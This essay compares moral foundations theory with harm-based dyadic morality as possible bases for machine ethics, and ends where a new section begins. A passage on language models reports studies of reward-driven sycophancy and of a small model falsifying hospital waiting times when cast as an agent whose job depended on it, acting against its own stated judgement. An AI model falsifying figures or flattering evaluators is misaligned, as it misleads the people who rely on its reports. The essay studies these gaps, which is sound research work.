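# Pluralist and harm-based accounts of moral judgement as bases for machine ethics

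## What machine ethics asks of moral psychology

Moral psychology studies how people come to judge acts right or wrong, and the emotions, norms and behaviour that go with those judgements. Philosophers have long used the name for a branch of their own subject, but much of the work is now empirical. Malle and Robbins, in *Modern Moral Psychology*, count over six thousand empirical journal articles since 2010. Machine ethics studies how artificial agents can act by moral standards, and how people can assess them by those standards. The two fields meet because anyone who wants a machine to take account of morality has to specify which considerations are moral, and psychologists disagree about that even for human beings.

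Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, calls the engineering of moral machines "artificial morality" and keeps "machine ethics" for the philosophical questions it raises, whereas Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, treat the two names as interchangeable. The broader use of "machine ethics" is more convenient because questions about building these machines often overlap with questions about judging them.

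### Artificial moral agents

Misselhorn defines an artificial moral agent as an AI system that can recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation and take them into account in its decisions and actions. Her simplest example is an autonomous robot vacuum cleaner with a ladybird in its path. It could suck the insect up, steer round it or chase it away. Commercial models cannot make this choice, though some researchers have tried to give a prototype an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. A care robot faces harder cases. If an old person has not moved for a while, the robot must decide whether to alert the relatives and how long to wait first, weighing the person's health against their privacy and autonomy.

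James Moor's classification of ethical agents, which Misselhorn sets out, helps to show how demanding the definition is. A digital watch that gets its owner to an appointment only has moral effects. A cash machine also has certain values built in by its designers, since it has to pay out the right sum. Moor's next level is the explicit ethical agent, which identifies morally relevant information as such and uses it to reach a decision, much as a chess program uses the position on the board to choose a move. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and so far only human beings qualify. Moor recommends that engineers aim for explicit agents. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use the term "functional morality" for roughly the same middle level, a capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them. Misselhorn adds that a machine with functional morality is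 not responsible for what it does, since responsibility requires free will and intentionality.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders define a moral agent much more loosely, as anything capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. Vishwanath and Slavkovik think the field tends to apply this definition. The ordinary vacuum cleaner meets it, since it can kill the ladybird. But a machine can meet it without distinguishing one feature of a situation from another, so it doesn't need a theory of moral judgement to qualify.

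The need is obvious on the stricter definition, because somebody has to decide which aspects are morally relevant. The rival accounts differ on this. Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgement draws on several evolved, culturally shaped sets of intuitions, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory of dyadic morality holds that people judge an act wrong to the degree that they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient, where a "patient" is any being they perceive as able to suffer. Morality as cooperation holds that moral rules are solutions to distinct problems of cooperation. Other pluralists keep several separate concerns without tracing them to foundations.

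Suppose, as a running example, that the owner of a household robot tells it to clean the bathroom, in private, with an old national flag. Does anything about this task give the robot a moral reason not to do it?

### Evaluating a machine and designing one

A theory of moral judgement could supply the categories people use to evaluate the behaviour of a machine of this kind, or the rules or objectives the machine uses to make decisions. These two uses are easy to confuse, but they have different requirements.

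Evaluation is the less demanding use of a theory of moral judgement. It requires only that the theory's categories pick out real differences and that a machine's score is related to what the machine later does. *AI Psychometrics* (2024), for example, gave several language models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the standard self-report test of how much a person endorses each foundation, and compared their scores with those of politically moderate Americans. The models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than the Americans did. That finding is informative even to a reader who thinks that purity is not a reason for anything.

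A model may score well for bad reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adopts Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A test that looks only at outputs cannot rule out a facsimile, a model that imitates the surface of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that existing tests rely too much on packaged scenarios in which the moral features already stand out, and then look mainly at the verdict. They would rather score whether a model finds the relevant features for itself, weighs them, and notices when it lacks information. A questionnaire organised by moral foundations seems open to the same criticism, since its items largely spell out the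 consideration at issue.

Researchers disagree about how badly models do on the harder kind of test. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent papers have overstated the failures, partly because open-ended questions do not draw out everything a model can produce. In its tests, leading models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses of cases, and these captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is good evidence that the models can list what matters in a case, but weaker evidence about which consideration would decide what a model did if it had to act.

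Misselhorn describes three approaches to designing moral machines. Top-down designers write moral principles into the software, which derives from them what to do in each case. Bottom-up designers let the system learn from data or experience, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and explain. Hybrid designers fix a framework of values first, then let learning adapt it to particular contexts. A psychological theory could serve as a rule in the first approach, as a scheme for labelling training data in the second, or as the starting framework in the third. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) takes an approach close to the first. It turns the pattern of agent, damage and patient into algebra that an AI agent could compute, and disclaims any contribution to the theory of morality itself. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*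 (2019) applied the same psychological theory in a discussion of utility functions, the numerical scores by which a system ranks outcomes.

Designing a machine takes more than a description of moral judgement, because the machine has to act even when two moral concerns conflict. A list of five foundations is enough to profile people's moral concerns, but a care robot cannot use it to decide whether to obey the patient or call the doctor until somebody adds a rule of priority. A single harm score seems better suited to such conflicts, although the designer still has to decide whose perception of harm to use.

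Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest that present-day AI is arguably utilitarian by design, because learning systems maximise a reward or minimise an error. That seems too quick, because a single number can combine fairness, loyalty and anything else its designers choose to include. Optimising one number therefore doesn't settle the choice between one moral concern and several. Vishwanath and Slavkovik also accept that designers can add norms and constraints.

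Designers could also start from something other than human morality. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls implementing human morality the natural approach, but raises the alternative of a normative theory made exclusively for artificial agents. Iason Gabriel, whom Vishwanath and Slavkovik quote, thinks the task is to select principles suited to a world of reasonable disagreement, rather than to find the true theory and install it. On his view, a designer would have some use for psychology, if only to learn what people disagree about.

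### How people judge, and what is right

Moral foundations theory and dyadic morality are descriptive accounts of how people make moral judgements. Utilitarianism and deontology are normative accounts of what is right or wrong. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best consequences. Under deontology, an act is permissible if it conforms to certain rules, such as the rule against treating people merely as means.

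Monism and pluralism cut across this. A monist thinks that moral judgement rests on one basic concern, and a pluralist thinks that it rests on several that do not reduce to one. Philosophers use the same two words for views about what makes acts wrong, so there are four positions to keep apart:

| | One thing makes acts wrong (normative monism) | Several things make acts wrong (normative pluralism) |
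|---|---|---|
| People judge by one basic concern (descriptive monism) | People condemn what looks harmful to them, and harm is indeed all that makes an act wrong. | People condemn only what looks harmful to them, and so they miss some wrongs, such as a broken promise that hurts nobody. |
| People judge by several concerns (descriptive pluralism) | People condemn disloyalty and impurity for their own sake, and they are mistaken, because only harm makes an act wrong. | People condemn disloyalty and impurity for their own sake, and they are right that more than harm counts, though perhaps wrong about what else does. |

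Readers tend to overlook the bottom left cell. A psychologist can find that people condemn impure acts that they do not think harmful, publish this as evidence for pluralism, and still believe that those people are confused. *Moral Pluralism*, a set of university lecture slides from 2025–26, makes the same distinction, noting that even if only harm or only happiness matters, whether people actually think that way is still a good question. The position in the top right cell is less common but consistent.

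Two other meanings of "pluralism" cause confusion, and neither is a claim about how many basic concerns a human judgement rests on. The first is variety between cultures, which a descriptive monist can accept. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, quoted in *Requisite Variety*, say that cultural learning shapes the harm template, which therefore allows for cultural pluralism. On their view, everyone looks for harm, but different societies find it in different places. The second meaning concerns machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues use "LLM pluralism" for the fact that one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints.

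Evaluators can do most of their work with the rows of the table, but a designer also has to choose a column. Whether evidence for a row can ever support a column is a separate dispute.

### Language models, their answers and their actions

Much of the recent evidence about machines concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the prediction is wrong. The first stage of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model".

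A base model continues text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers address this difference in post-training by training the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others (reinforcement learning). When the rewards come from people's preferences between answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

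This later training shapes the moral answers too. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) describes human feedback as shifting the model's output probabilities towards desirable answers, after which models show preferences closer to human values. It also notes a side effect, sycophancy, in which the model produces what appeals to the human evaluator over what is true. Some developers write down the values they want. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document directly in training, to produce artificial training data and to rank responses. Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it. A model's answer to a moral question therefore reflects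 both what people have written and what a developer rewarded, and it is hard to tell from the answer alone how much each contributed.

Developers can also surround a model with additional software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, pursue goals and interact with the world, for example by sending a message or changing a record. These actions may not agree with the model's answers, because "Is this wrong?" and "get this done" are different inputs, and training may have pushed the responses to them in different directions. People are not always consistent either. Malle and Robbins stress that the processes behind an agent's own behaviour are distinct from those behind an observer's judgement, and that conclusions about one need not carry over to the other.

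In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between stated values and choices in both language models and people. They gave ten models and 47 people a standard values questionnaire, then multiple-choice dilemmas drawn from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, with each option expressing a different value. Values on the questionnaire correlated only weakly with values in the choices, at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. But both measures relied on answers to written questions, so the study compares two kinds of self-report more than it compares stated values with conduct.

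*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) puts the same situation to a model twice, once as an observer and once as the person who must act. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus for a wait under 30 minutes, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. Asked which option Dana should choose, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, settled on the honest figure. When it was cast as Dana and told to reply with only a letter, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

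In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screen, the model usually chose the option it had judged wrong. Without the incentive, the rate was about one in ten. Some of the gap between judgement and action therefore has nothing to do with temptation, and probably arises because the model reasoned before judging but not before acting. The screen selected scenarios partly by how the model had acted in them, so the one-in-five rate is not an estimate of how often models behave this way in general. The difference between the two rates is also only just distinguishable from zero. A finer measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to each option, shows the effect of the incentive more clearly.

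The comparison between training recipes is more informative. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 start from the same pre-trained weights. Across all 586 scenarios in that comparison, the incentive widened the gap between judging and acting in Meta's model but had no detectable effect in Tulu 3. So pre-training alone does not determine whether a model acts on its stated judgement. These are small models and the work is a preprint, so it would be rash to assume the figures hold for the largest systems.

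Reblitz-Richardson found that letting models reason before acting helped in both models that had a gap. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they went on to write in 4,941 scenarios, and found a mismatch that persisted even with explicit reasoning. The first study measured choices from a menu and the second measured free text, so both could be right. Reblitz-Richardson also tried cases in which obeying a written approval rule would harm an absent third party. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule and away from the option that would have protected that person.

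## Moral foundations and perceived harm as rival theories

Moral foundations theory and the theory of dyadic morality disagree most sharply about acts with no obvious victim, such as cleaning a bathroom with a flag. It is harder to explain why observers condemn these acts than why they condemn falsifying a hospital's waiting times. Nearly any theory of moral judgement can explain the hospital case, because the act is dishonest and patients could suffer for it.

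### From justice to five foundations

Moral foundations theory began as a reaction against the idea that morality has a single subject. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of morality in the late 1960s, thought this subject was justice. On his account, children everywhere practise taking other people's points of view, and this teaches them what is fair. They may come to value loyalty and authority at the fourth of his six stages, but those who go further accept authority only where it promotes justice.

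*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) describes how the list grew from there. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that girls and women also develop an ethic of care, which does not derive from the ethic of justice, and Kohlberg eventually conceded the point. Elliot Turiel defined the moral domain as justice, rights and welfare. All three still took morality to be about how individuals treat each other. Turiel classed rules about worship, or about being a good member of a group, as social conventions.

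Richard Shweder, who did his research in Bhubaneswar, India, thought that this definition captured mainly the concerns of secular Western societies. He distinguished an ethic of autonomy (harm, rights and justice), an ethic of community (duty, respect and loyalty) and an ethic of divinity (purity, sanctity and sin). Alan Fiske proposed four models of social relationships: communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. Jonathan Haidt worked with both men and wanted to combine their schemes, but they did not fit together well because Shweder was classifying what people say about morality, while Fiske was analysing how they relate to each other.

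Haidt then joined Craig Joseph, who was studying how concepts of virtue vary between cultures. They looked for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and already had an evolutionary explanation. Their reading included a list of human universals and Frans de Waal's account of the "building blocks" of morality in other primates. In their 2004 paper they compared these concerns to taste receptors, because the world's cuisines differ greatly but all have to please a tongue with the same five receptors.

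The table gives their five candidates, with examples from Graham and colleagues, who now call the fifth "sanctity".

| Foundation | Problem it helped ancestors to solve | Original triggers | Present-day triggers | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cartoon characters | Compassion, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
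| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A threat to the group | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors |
| Authority | Forging useful relationships within hierarchies | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, "deviant" sexuality | Disgust |

Moral foundations theory relies heavily on the difference between what originally triggered a moral response and what triggers it today. A vending machine that keeps a dollar without dispensing anything sets off a response that evolved for cheats, although it has not cheated anybody. Similarly, the theory can explain moral hostility to immigrants as an extension of disease avoidance without endorsing the hostility. The psychologist John Jost objected that calling loyalty, authority and purity "moral" could legitimise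 jingoism, blind obedience and prejudice. Graham and colleagues reply that their theory is purely descriptive, though they admit that some of their earlier writing did not clearly separate description from endorsement.

### Four claims and five criteria

Graham and colleagues reduce moral foundations theory to four claims: nativism, cultural learning, intuitionism and pluralism. They say the theory would have to be abandoned if psychologists disproved or generally abandoned any one of these claims.

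Nativism is the claim that the moral mind has a "first draft". "Innate" here means organised in advance of experience, which leaves much room for revision. Mineka and Cook illustrated this kind of preparation in an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes. The monkeys learned to fear a plastic snake after watching a single video of an adult reacting fearfully to it, but a video of an adult apparently afraid of plastic flowers did not teach them to fear flowers. Evolution had prepared them to learn one fear but not the other. Graham and colleagues think that, for much the same reason, children are probably quicker to learn revenge than to learn to love their enemies. This is plausible, but the monkey experiment is an analogy for the claim about children, not evidence for it.

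According to moral foundations theory, cultural learning shapes people's innate moral capacities. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods, and by adulthood she will start to bow automatically on meeting a respected politician. A girl in a secular American household begins with the same capacities but gets no such practice, and she is more likely to grow up with anti-authoritarian values. Graham and colleagues chose the word "foundation" by analogy with stone platforms, which limit what people can easily build on them. A society may still build a tall temple on one platform and let the others decay.

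The intuitionist claim, from Haidt's 2001 social intuitionist model, is that a moral judgement usually arrives as a sudden feeling that something is good or bad, without the person being aware of having weighed the evidence. Reasoning tends to come afterwards, mostly so that people can defend the judgement to others. This matters for the dispute about harm because someone who calls an act wrong "because it hurts people" may be giving a reason that played no part in the judgement.

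Pluralism is the claim that our ancestors faced several recurring social problems and that there is no reason to expect natural selection to have solved them all with one mechanism. This argument makes a single moral mechanism less likely in advance, but it can't show how many mechanisms there are, and Graham and colleagues say they don't know.

They also acknowledge a common complaint that the list was arbitrary, since Haidt and Joseph drew it from five books and articles. In 2013, nine years after the original list, Graham and colleagues therefore published criteria for deciding what counts as a foundation:

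1. People commonly make third-party judgements about it, condemning acts that have no direct effect on themselves. Gossip is a good place to look.
2. Violations set off quick, automatic feelings, and these are more specific than "bad": "cruel", say, or "unfair".
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal. Evidence from hunter-gatherer societies carries extra weight.
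4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, ideally from other primates and from young children.
5. An evolutionary model, preferably one that already exists, explains what advantage the trait gave to those who had it.

A new candidate must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list. Graham and colleagues exclude equality because they think fairness and perhaps liberty already account for it.

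Fairness does well on these criteria. People in very different societies gossip about cheats, and nobody has found a society in which reciprocity doesn't matter. Infants notice when third parties are treated unfairly, and Robert Trivers's theory of reciprocal altruism provides the evolutionary model. The evidence from other primates is the weakest, and Graham and colleagues describe it as largely anecdotal and disputed.

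Purity does much worse on innate preparedness. Graham and colleagues know of no evidence for it in other primates or in infants, and they presume that it evolved most recently, perhaps alongside religion. The closest they come to evidence is the children's game of "cooties", in which a child passes on imaginary contamination. The game tends to appear at seven or eight, without encouragement from adults, but by that age children have had years to learn what disgusts their parents. Purity matters most of the foundations in the argument with dyadic morality, and it stays on the list with one criterion largely unmet. The criteria therefore serve more to compare candidates than to decide which ones qualify. Graham and colleagues modelled them on Paul Ekman's criteria for basic emotions, which some emotions meet cleanly and others only to a degree.

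Moral foundations theorists have always treated their list of foundations as open to revision. In 2007 they offered 1,000 dollars to anyone who could establish a new foundation, or show that two should be merged or one removed. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries received 500 dollars each. Jost proposed liberty and oppression, Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde proposed waste and inefficiency, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner proposed ownership. Honesty is another candidate, partly because people mention it more than any other concern when researchers ask what they feel guilty about. Ravi Iyer, who co-wrote the chapter, has questioned whether loyalty and authority are worth separating.

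Graham and colleagues compare counting moral foundations to counting planets. Millions of objects orbit the sun, and astronomers have to decide which are important enough to count. The comparison is apt, but if the number of foundations depends partly on which distinctions researchers find useful, then the list is partly a classification, which can be useful without matching separate mechanisms in the mind.

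### A template with two minds

Haidt and Joseph sorted moral concerns into kinds. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argued in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* that people understand moral wrongs of every kind through one mental template of an agent who intends and a patient who suffers.

A template is looser than a definition. It is hard to define "dog" in a way that covers tailless pugs, hairless Chihuahuas and basenjis, which don't bark, but people who hear the word still picture a furry animal that barks and has a tail. Similarly, murder fits the moral template better than disrespect does, though people may call both immoral.

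The template is based on research into how people perceive minds. In a large survey, respondents judged the mental capacities of various beings, including adults, babies, animals and God. Their answers fell along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Respondents tended to assign moral responsibility to beings they saw as high in agency, and moral rights to beings they saw as high in experience. Adult humans have both, while corporations have agency but little experience. People want to protect a puppy but do not blame it, since it has experience without much agency.

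Gray and colleagues support the link between perceiving minds and moral judgement with evidence about people who perceive minds unusually. People with higher scores for autistic traits attributed less agency to adults, while those with higher scores for psychopathy attributed less experience to adults, children and animals. Ordinary people also adjust their perceptions when it suits them. In one study, participants who ate beef jerky as instructed ascribed less mind to cows than participants who ate cashews. These findings make a good case that perceiving minds matters to moral judgement, but they don't show that every moral judgement depends on it. A foundation theorist could accept most of them as facts about care.

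Gray's group has since defined harm more precisely. The damage must pass from an agent to a patient, written A → P. A fall or an earthquake may injure people, but it is not harm in this sense without an intentional agent. Harm also depends on what the observer perceives. A factory farmer and a smallholder may disagree about whether the same caged turkey has a mind capable of suffering, and only the one who sees it as suffering sees harm.

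Harm in this sense comes in degrees. The clearer the intention, the vulnerability and the causal connection, the more harmful and immoral an act should seem. People strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old, and hardly condemn a one-year-old who squashes an ant. They are more forgiving of a drug company that raises a price through an intermediary than of one that raises it directly. In a timed task, participants took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, about 800 for lying and about 850 for gossip.

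Besides being perceived as harmful, an immoral act breaks a norm and provokes a bad feeling. Spitting in your own soup before you eat it does both, but it lacks the force of a moral wrong. Gray's group thinks this is because it has no victim.

To test whether perceived harm causes condemnation, the group used invented verbs. Participants read, under time pressure, that John "gished", or that he gished Mary, by accident or on purpose, and that she laughed or cried. They condemned the act more when it involved a second person, when John intended it, and when Mary cried. The experiment is elegant because the verb has no moral meaning of its own. It shows that perceived harm is enough to produce condemnation, which foundation theorists accept, but they deny that perceived harm is necessary.

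People also tend to fill in a missing part of the dyad, which Gray and colleagues call dyadic completion. If an act seems wrong but has no victim, they perceive one, often a child. If there is suffering but no culprit, they may blame a corporation, God or, as in medieval Europe, an animal such as a pig. When both a bad agent and a sufferer are present, people more readily see the agent as the cause of the suffering. For example, they hold a driver more responsible for a crash when he was rushing home to hide cocaine than when his errand was innocent.

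Moral typecasting is the related idea that people find it hard to see the same person as both a moral agent and a moral patient. People see both heroes and villains as less sensitive to pain than others. They also blame known victims less than known heroes for doing something wrong. At the height of the AIDS epidemic, sympathy for men with HIV depended on whether observers saw them as helpless and sick or as responsible for their own misfortune.

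Completion lets the theory explain more but makes it harder to test. Gray's group propose that perceived harm makes an act seem wrong and perceived wrongness makes it seem harmful. They call this feedback the dyadic loop and use it to explain how small moral disagreements grow into large ones. If the loop exists, ratings of harm and wrongness will be correlated whichever came first. But Haidt would expect the same correlation if people judged first and looked for a victim afterwards.

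### Many values, but no separate mechanisms

In its theory of dyadic morality, Gray's group accepts that people care about loyalty and purity but rejects the idea that each of these concerns has its own mental mechanism.

The argument depends on a distinction between holding a value and moralising it. Arriving late for a job interview is foolish, but arriving late for your daughter's wedding is closer to a moral failing, and the difference seems to be that somebody gets hurt. Gray's group thinks the same holds for purity. Two people can agree that teenage sex violates the value of chastity and still disagree about whether it is immoral, because one thinks it harms teenagers and the other does not.

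On this view, there is no fixed number of moral concerns. Five kinds of agent, twenty kinds of act and fifteen kinds of patient would already give 1,500 combinations. The five foundations are then something like genres of music, which are useful for classifying music but don't explain how people hear it. Gray's group also accuses foundation theorists of circularity. If "purity" means a tendency to moralise deviant sex, it cannot explain why somebody condemns deviant sex.

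The charge would fail if purity were a distinct mechanism. Much of the dispute is therefore about what foundation theorists mean by a "module". Haidt has compared modules to little switches in the brain. Gray's group takes this to mean that each foundation should respond to its own class of acts and produce its own emotion, independently of the others. People's scores on the different foundations correlate strongly, which is evidence against independence to the extent that the questionnaires are reliable.

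In a reply for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto call this version of their theory a straw man. They use "foundation" to mean only that evolution has prepared certain classes of social concern to become moral during a child's development. Graham and colleagues had written in 2013 that readers could accept the theory without embracing modules. But in the same chapter they placed themselves near the "maximalist" end of the range of nativist views, so Gray's group had some basis for the stronger reading.

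The weaker version is easier to believe, but it gives critics less to test, because five evolved tendencies can overlap a good deal and still be distinct. It is hard to say how much overlap would count against this version, and the foundation theorists have not set a threshold.

### The flag on each account

Suppose somebody hears about the household robot whose owner told it to clean the bathroom with an old flag. According to moral foundations theory, a listener from a culture that cultivates loyalty feels something like a flash of "betrayal". If the flag is also sacred to this listener, purity adds to the reaction. The listener can react this way without thinking of a victim. When they go on to talk about the insult to veterans, they may well be trying to justify a feeling they already had. A listener whose upbringing gave loyalty little weight will wonder why anyone objects.

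On the dyadic account, the listener notices a broken norm, finds it unpleasant and sees somebody or something as harmed. The cleaning happens in private, so nobody is present to take offence, but the listener may see the nation or the memory of dead soldiers as vulnerable, or think that fellow citizens will suffer if such symbols lose their meaning. A listener who sees no victim at all should find the owner's choice of rag tasteless but not immoral. The robot also makes it less clear who the agent is. A listener who sees little intention in a machine will presumably blame the owner.

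In 2015 Chelsea Schein and Gray asked liberals and conservatives to compare acts such as burning your country's flag in private and signing a secret pledge to hire only people of your own race. Conservatives judged the disloyal acts both more wrong and more harmful than liberals did. The result fits dyadic morality, but it is also consistent with conservatives reacting to the disloyalty first and then seeing harm in it.

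The two theories do make different predictions, though some of the differences are matters of emphasis:

| Question | Moral foundations theory | Dyadic morality |
|---|---|---|
| Can an act seem seriously wrong to people who see no harm in it? | Yes, if it triggers loyalty, authority or purity. | Only rarely, and the judgement should be unstable. |
| What happens when people must answer quickly? | Condemnation comes at once, and talk of harm is often a later justification. | People see harm at once, and more of it than when they have time to think. |
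| How does disgust affect judgement? | It can make a judgement harsher directly, especially about purity. | It works largely by making an act seem harmful. |
| Does each kind of wrong have its own emotion? | Yes, as a tendency: disgust goes with impurity, for example. | No. Apparent links disappear with proper controls. |
| Does intention matter equally for all wrongs? | No. It can matter less for purity than for care. | It matters more for more severe wrongs, of whatever kind. |
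| Why do liberals and conservatives disagree? | They give the foundations different weights. | They disagree about who or what can be harmed. |
| Which values can become moral? | Mainly those that evolution prepared people to moralise. | Any value, once people see its violation as harmful. |

The most direct test of the two theories is whether people condemn acts that the participants themselves, and not just the researchers who wrote the story, see as harmless. Political differences are much less useful as a test, because supporters of each theory can redescribe the other's evidence in their own terms. For example, a conservative who sees the nation as a vulnerable victim looks very much like one who gives loyalty a high weight.

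A further test would be to change what people believe about the victim. If they come to accept that cleaning with the flag harms nobody, dyadic morality implies that their condemnation should fade, whereas moral foundations theory implies that much of it should remain. However, Gray's group expects that when someone argues the original victim away, people will perceive a new one through completion. Persistent condemnation therefore won't refute dyadic morality unless the experimenter also checks that people perceive no new victim.

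### Whether "harm" stretches to fit every case

The main objection to dyadic morality is that it succeeds by stretching the word "harm". Graham and colleagues compare it to the bed of Procrustes, the mythical host who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit. They accuse dyadic theorists of stretching "harm" to cover anything that people perceive as morally bad and excluding whatever still doesn't fit. In the SPSP reply, Haidt, Graham and Ditto complain that impurity now counts as harm to the soul and disrespect as harm to authority. If every offence counts as harm to something, the claim that all wrongs are harms is uninformative.

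Gray's group answers that researchers can measure perceived harm separately from judgements of wrongness. They can ask one question about how wrong an act is and others about whether anybody suffered, how vulnerable the victim was and what the agent intended. Ratings of wrongness could then differ from ratings of harm. The group also says it would consider the theory refuted if evidence showed that intuitive perceptions of harm have no causal link to intuitive judgements of immorality once researchers control for norms and feelings.

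This answer seems right to me in principle, because it makes the theory refutable. In at least one study the ratings did diverge. Chinese participants associated immorality more with being uncivilised than with being harmful, and rated somebody who refused an elderly person a seat on the bus worse than somebody who murdered one. Gray's group suspects that the researchers had measured politeness, and points out that its own theory gives norms a role. Both replies are reasonable, and the finding is odd enough to justify some suspicion. But a theory with three ingredients can always attribute an awkward result about harm to one of the other two, unless its supporters say beforehand how much each should contribute.

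Measuring harm separately has limits too, because a participant who finds an act disgusting may tick "harmful" simply to express disapproval. Gray's group tries to rule this out by controlling for general unpleasantness and using more specific measures. In one study, perceived harm accounted for thirty times as much of the variation in moral opposition to genetically modified food as disgust did, even though other researchers had linked this opposition to purity. As the group acknowledges, however, the study was correlational, so completion could have produced part of the relationship.

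The worry that harm is being stretched is more serious when the victim is a value. One of Shweder's Indian informants said that a widow who ate "hot" food would lose her sanctity. Gray's group calls such a value an intermediary of harm, because people see it as vulnerable and think that damaging it leads to tangible suffering. The account holds if people do trace the damage to somebody's suffering. But if they condemn damage to sanctity whether or not anyone suffers, "harming purity" is only another way of saying "being impure". The group admitted in its fullest statement of the theory that nobody had yet tested this part.

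The foundation theorists also list three findings that they think a harm account has to leave out. Incidental disgust, such as from a bad smell in the room, made people's moral judgements harsher. Intention mattered less to judgements of incest than to judgements of assault. People also judge some characters harshly for acts that do less harm than others, or none.

Disgust is the least troubling of these, because dyadic morality already includes negative feeling and later researchers have questioned how robust the effect of incidental disgust is. On intention, Gray's group replies that people regard violence such as murder as worse than incest, so every component of the judgement, including intention, has a larger effect. This could well be true, and a study that matched the acts for severity would settle it.

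The reply about character is less convincing. People think worse of a man who beats a cat than of a man who beats a woman, even though they consider beating the woman the worse act. Gray's group points out that people also expect the cat-beater to enjoy others' suffering and to be less likely to help the homeless, and concludes that judgements of character track a general capacity for harm. That may be so, but it extends "harm" from what an act does to a victim to what a person might do to anybody, which is the kind of extension Graham and colleagues complained of.

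### Parsimony and the Volkswagen

A theory with one template looks simpler than a theory with five foundations, and scientists generally prefer simpler theories. Graham and colleagues accept this preference but think that it leads monists to give up too much of what they set out to explain.

In the SPSP reply, Haidt, Graham and Ditto compare dyadic morality to a diesel Volkswagen that one of them had bought. The car was supposed to combine performance, low fuel consumption and low emissions, but its engine behaved differently during emissions tests. Dyadic morality is presented as simpler than its rival, better supported and more welcoming to cultural differences, but they say that it too changes when it is tested. The introductions to the papers claim that all morality comes down to harm. The experiments test the claim that harm is "central", meaning more important, more frequent or easier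 to bring to mind than other concerns, which still account for a substantial part of people's judgements. The experiments therefore support a claim that isn't especially simple and leave the simpler one untested.

They add that the weaker claim, that harm is only the most common moral concern, is hardly new, since Haidt and others reported a mostly harm-based morality among educated Westerners in 1993. This is the strongest part of the reply. Both theories can be true if only the weaker claim holds.

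Their objections to the 2015 experiments are more technical but also damaging. Schein and Gray reported few statistically significant differences between liberals and conservatives. The samples that the reply criticises had 79 to 111 people, and the conservative group included everyone who did not identify as liberal, even moderates. Both problems make real differences harder to detect, so finding few of them is weak evidence that liberals and conservatives share one moral template. The critics also say that fairness kept emerging as a concern that did not reduce to harm.

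The foundation theorists also made some concessions. They agree that judgements of harm are more common than judgements based on the other foundations, certainly in Western cultures and perhaps in traditional ones. They admit that their earlier writing sometimes suggested that all the foundations matter equally in everyday life. They also accept dyadic completion, so they expect people to see victims in acts that violate loyalty or purity, and they can no longer treat every mention of a victim as a conscious afterthought.

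They do think that dyadic morality has been extended too far, and they name political psychology as a field to which it is ill-suited. Gray still works in that field. Gray and Pratt's (2025) review for the *Annual Review of Psychology* is titled *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, which names both areas where foundation theorists claim that pluralism has the advantage.

Counting mechanisms doesn't settle which theory is simpler. Dyadic morality needs norms, feelings and perceived harm, plus an explanation of why one person sees a nation as vulnerable and another doesn't. Haidt, Graham and Ditto say that this moves the problem without solving it. Gray's group makes the same objection to "purity", which doesn't explain why some people care about it and others don't. Both objections are fair, but dyadic morality does at least give researchers something to test next. They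 can ask what people believe about souls, foetuses or the fate of the nation, and see whether those beliefs predict what they condemn. A foundation theorist will answer that the condemnation may have shaped the beliefs, and only experiments that change the beliefs can show how far that is true.

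## Pluralist accounts that do without foundations

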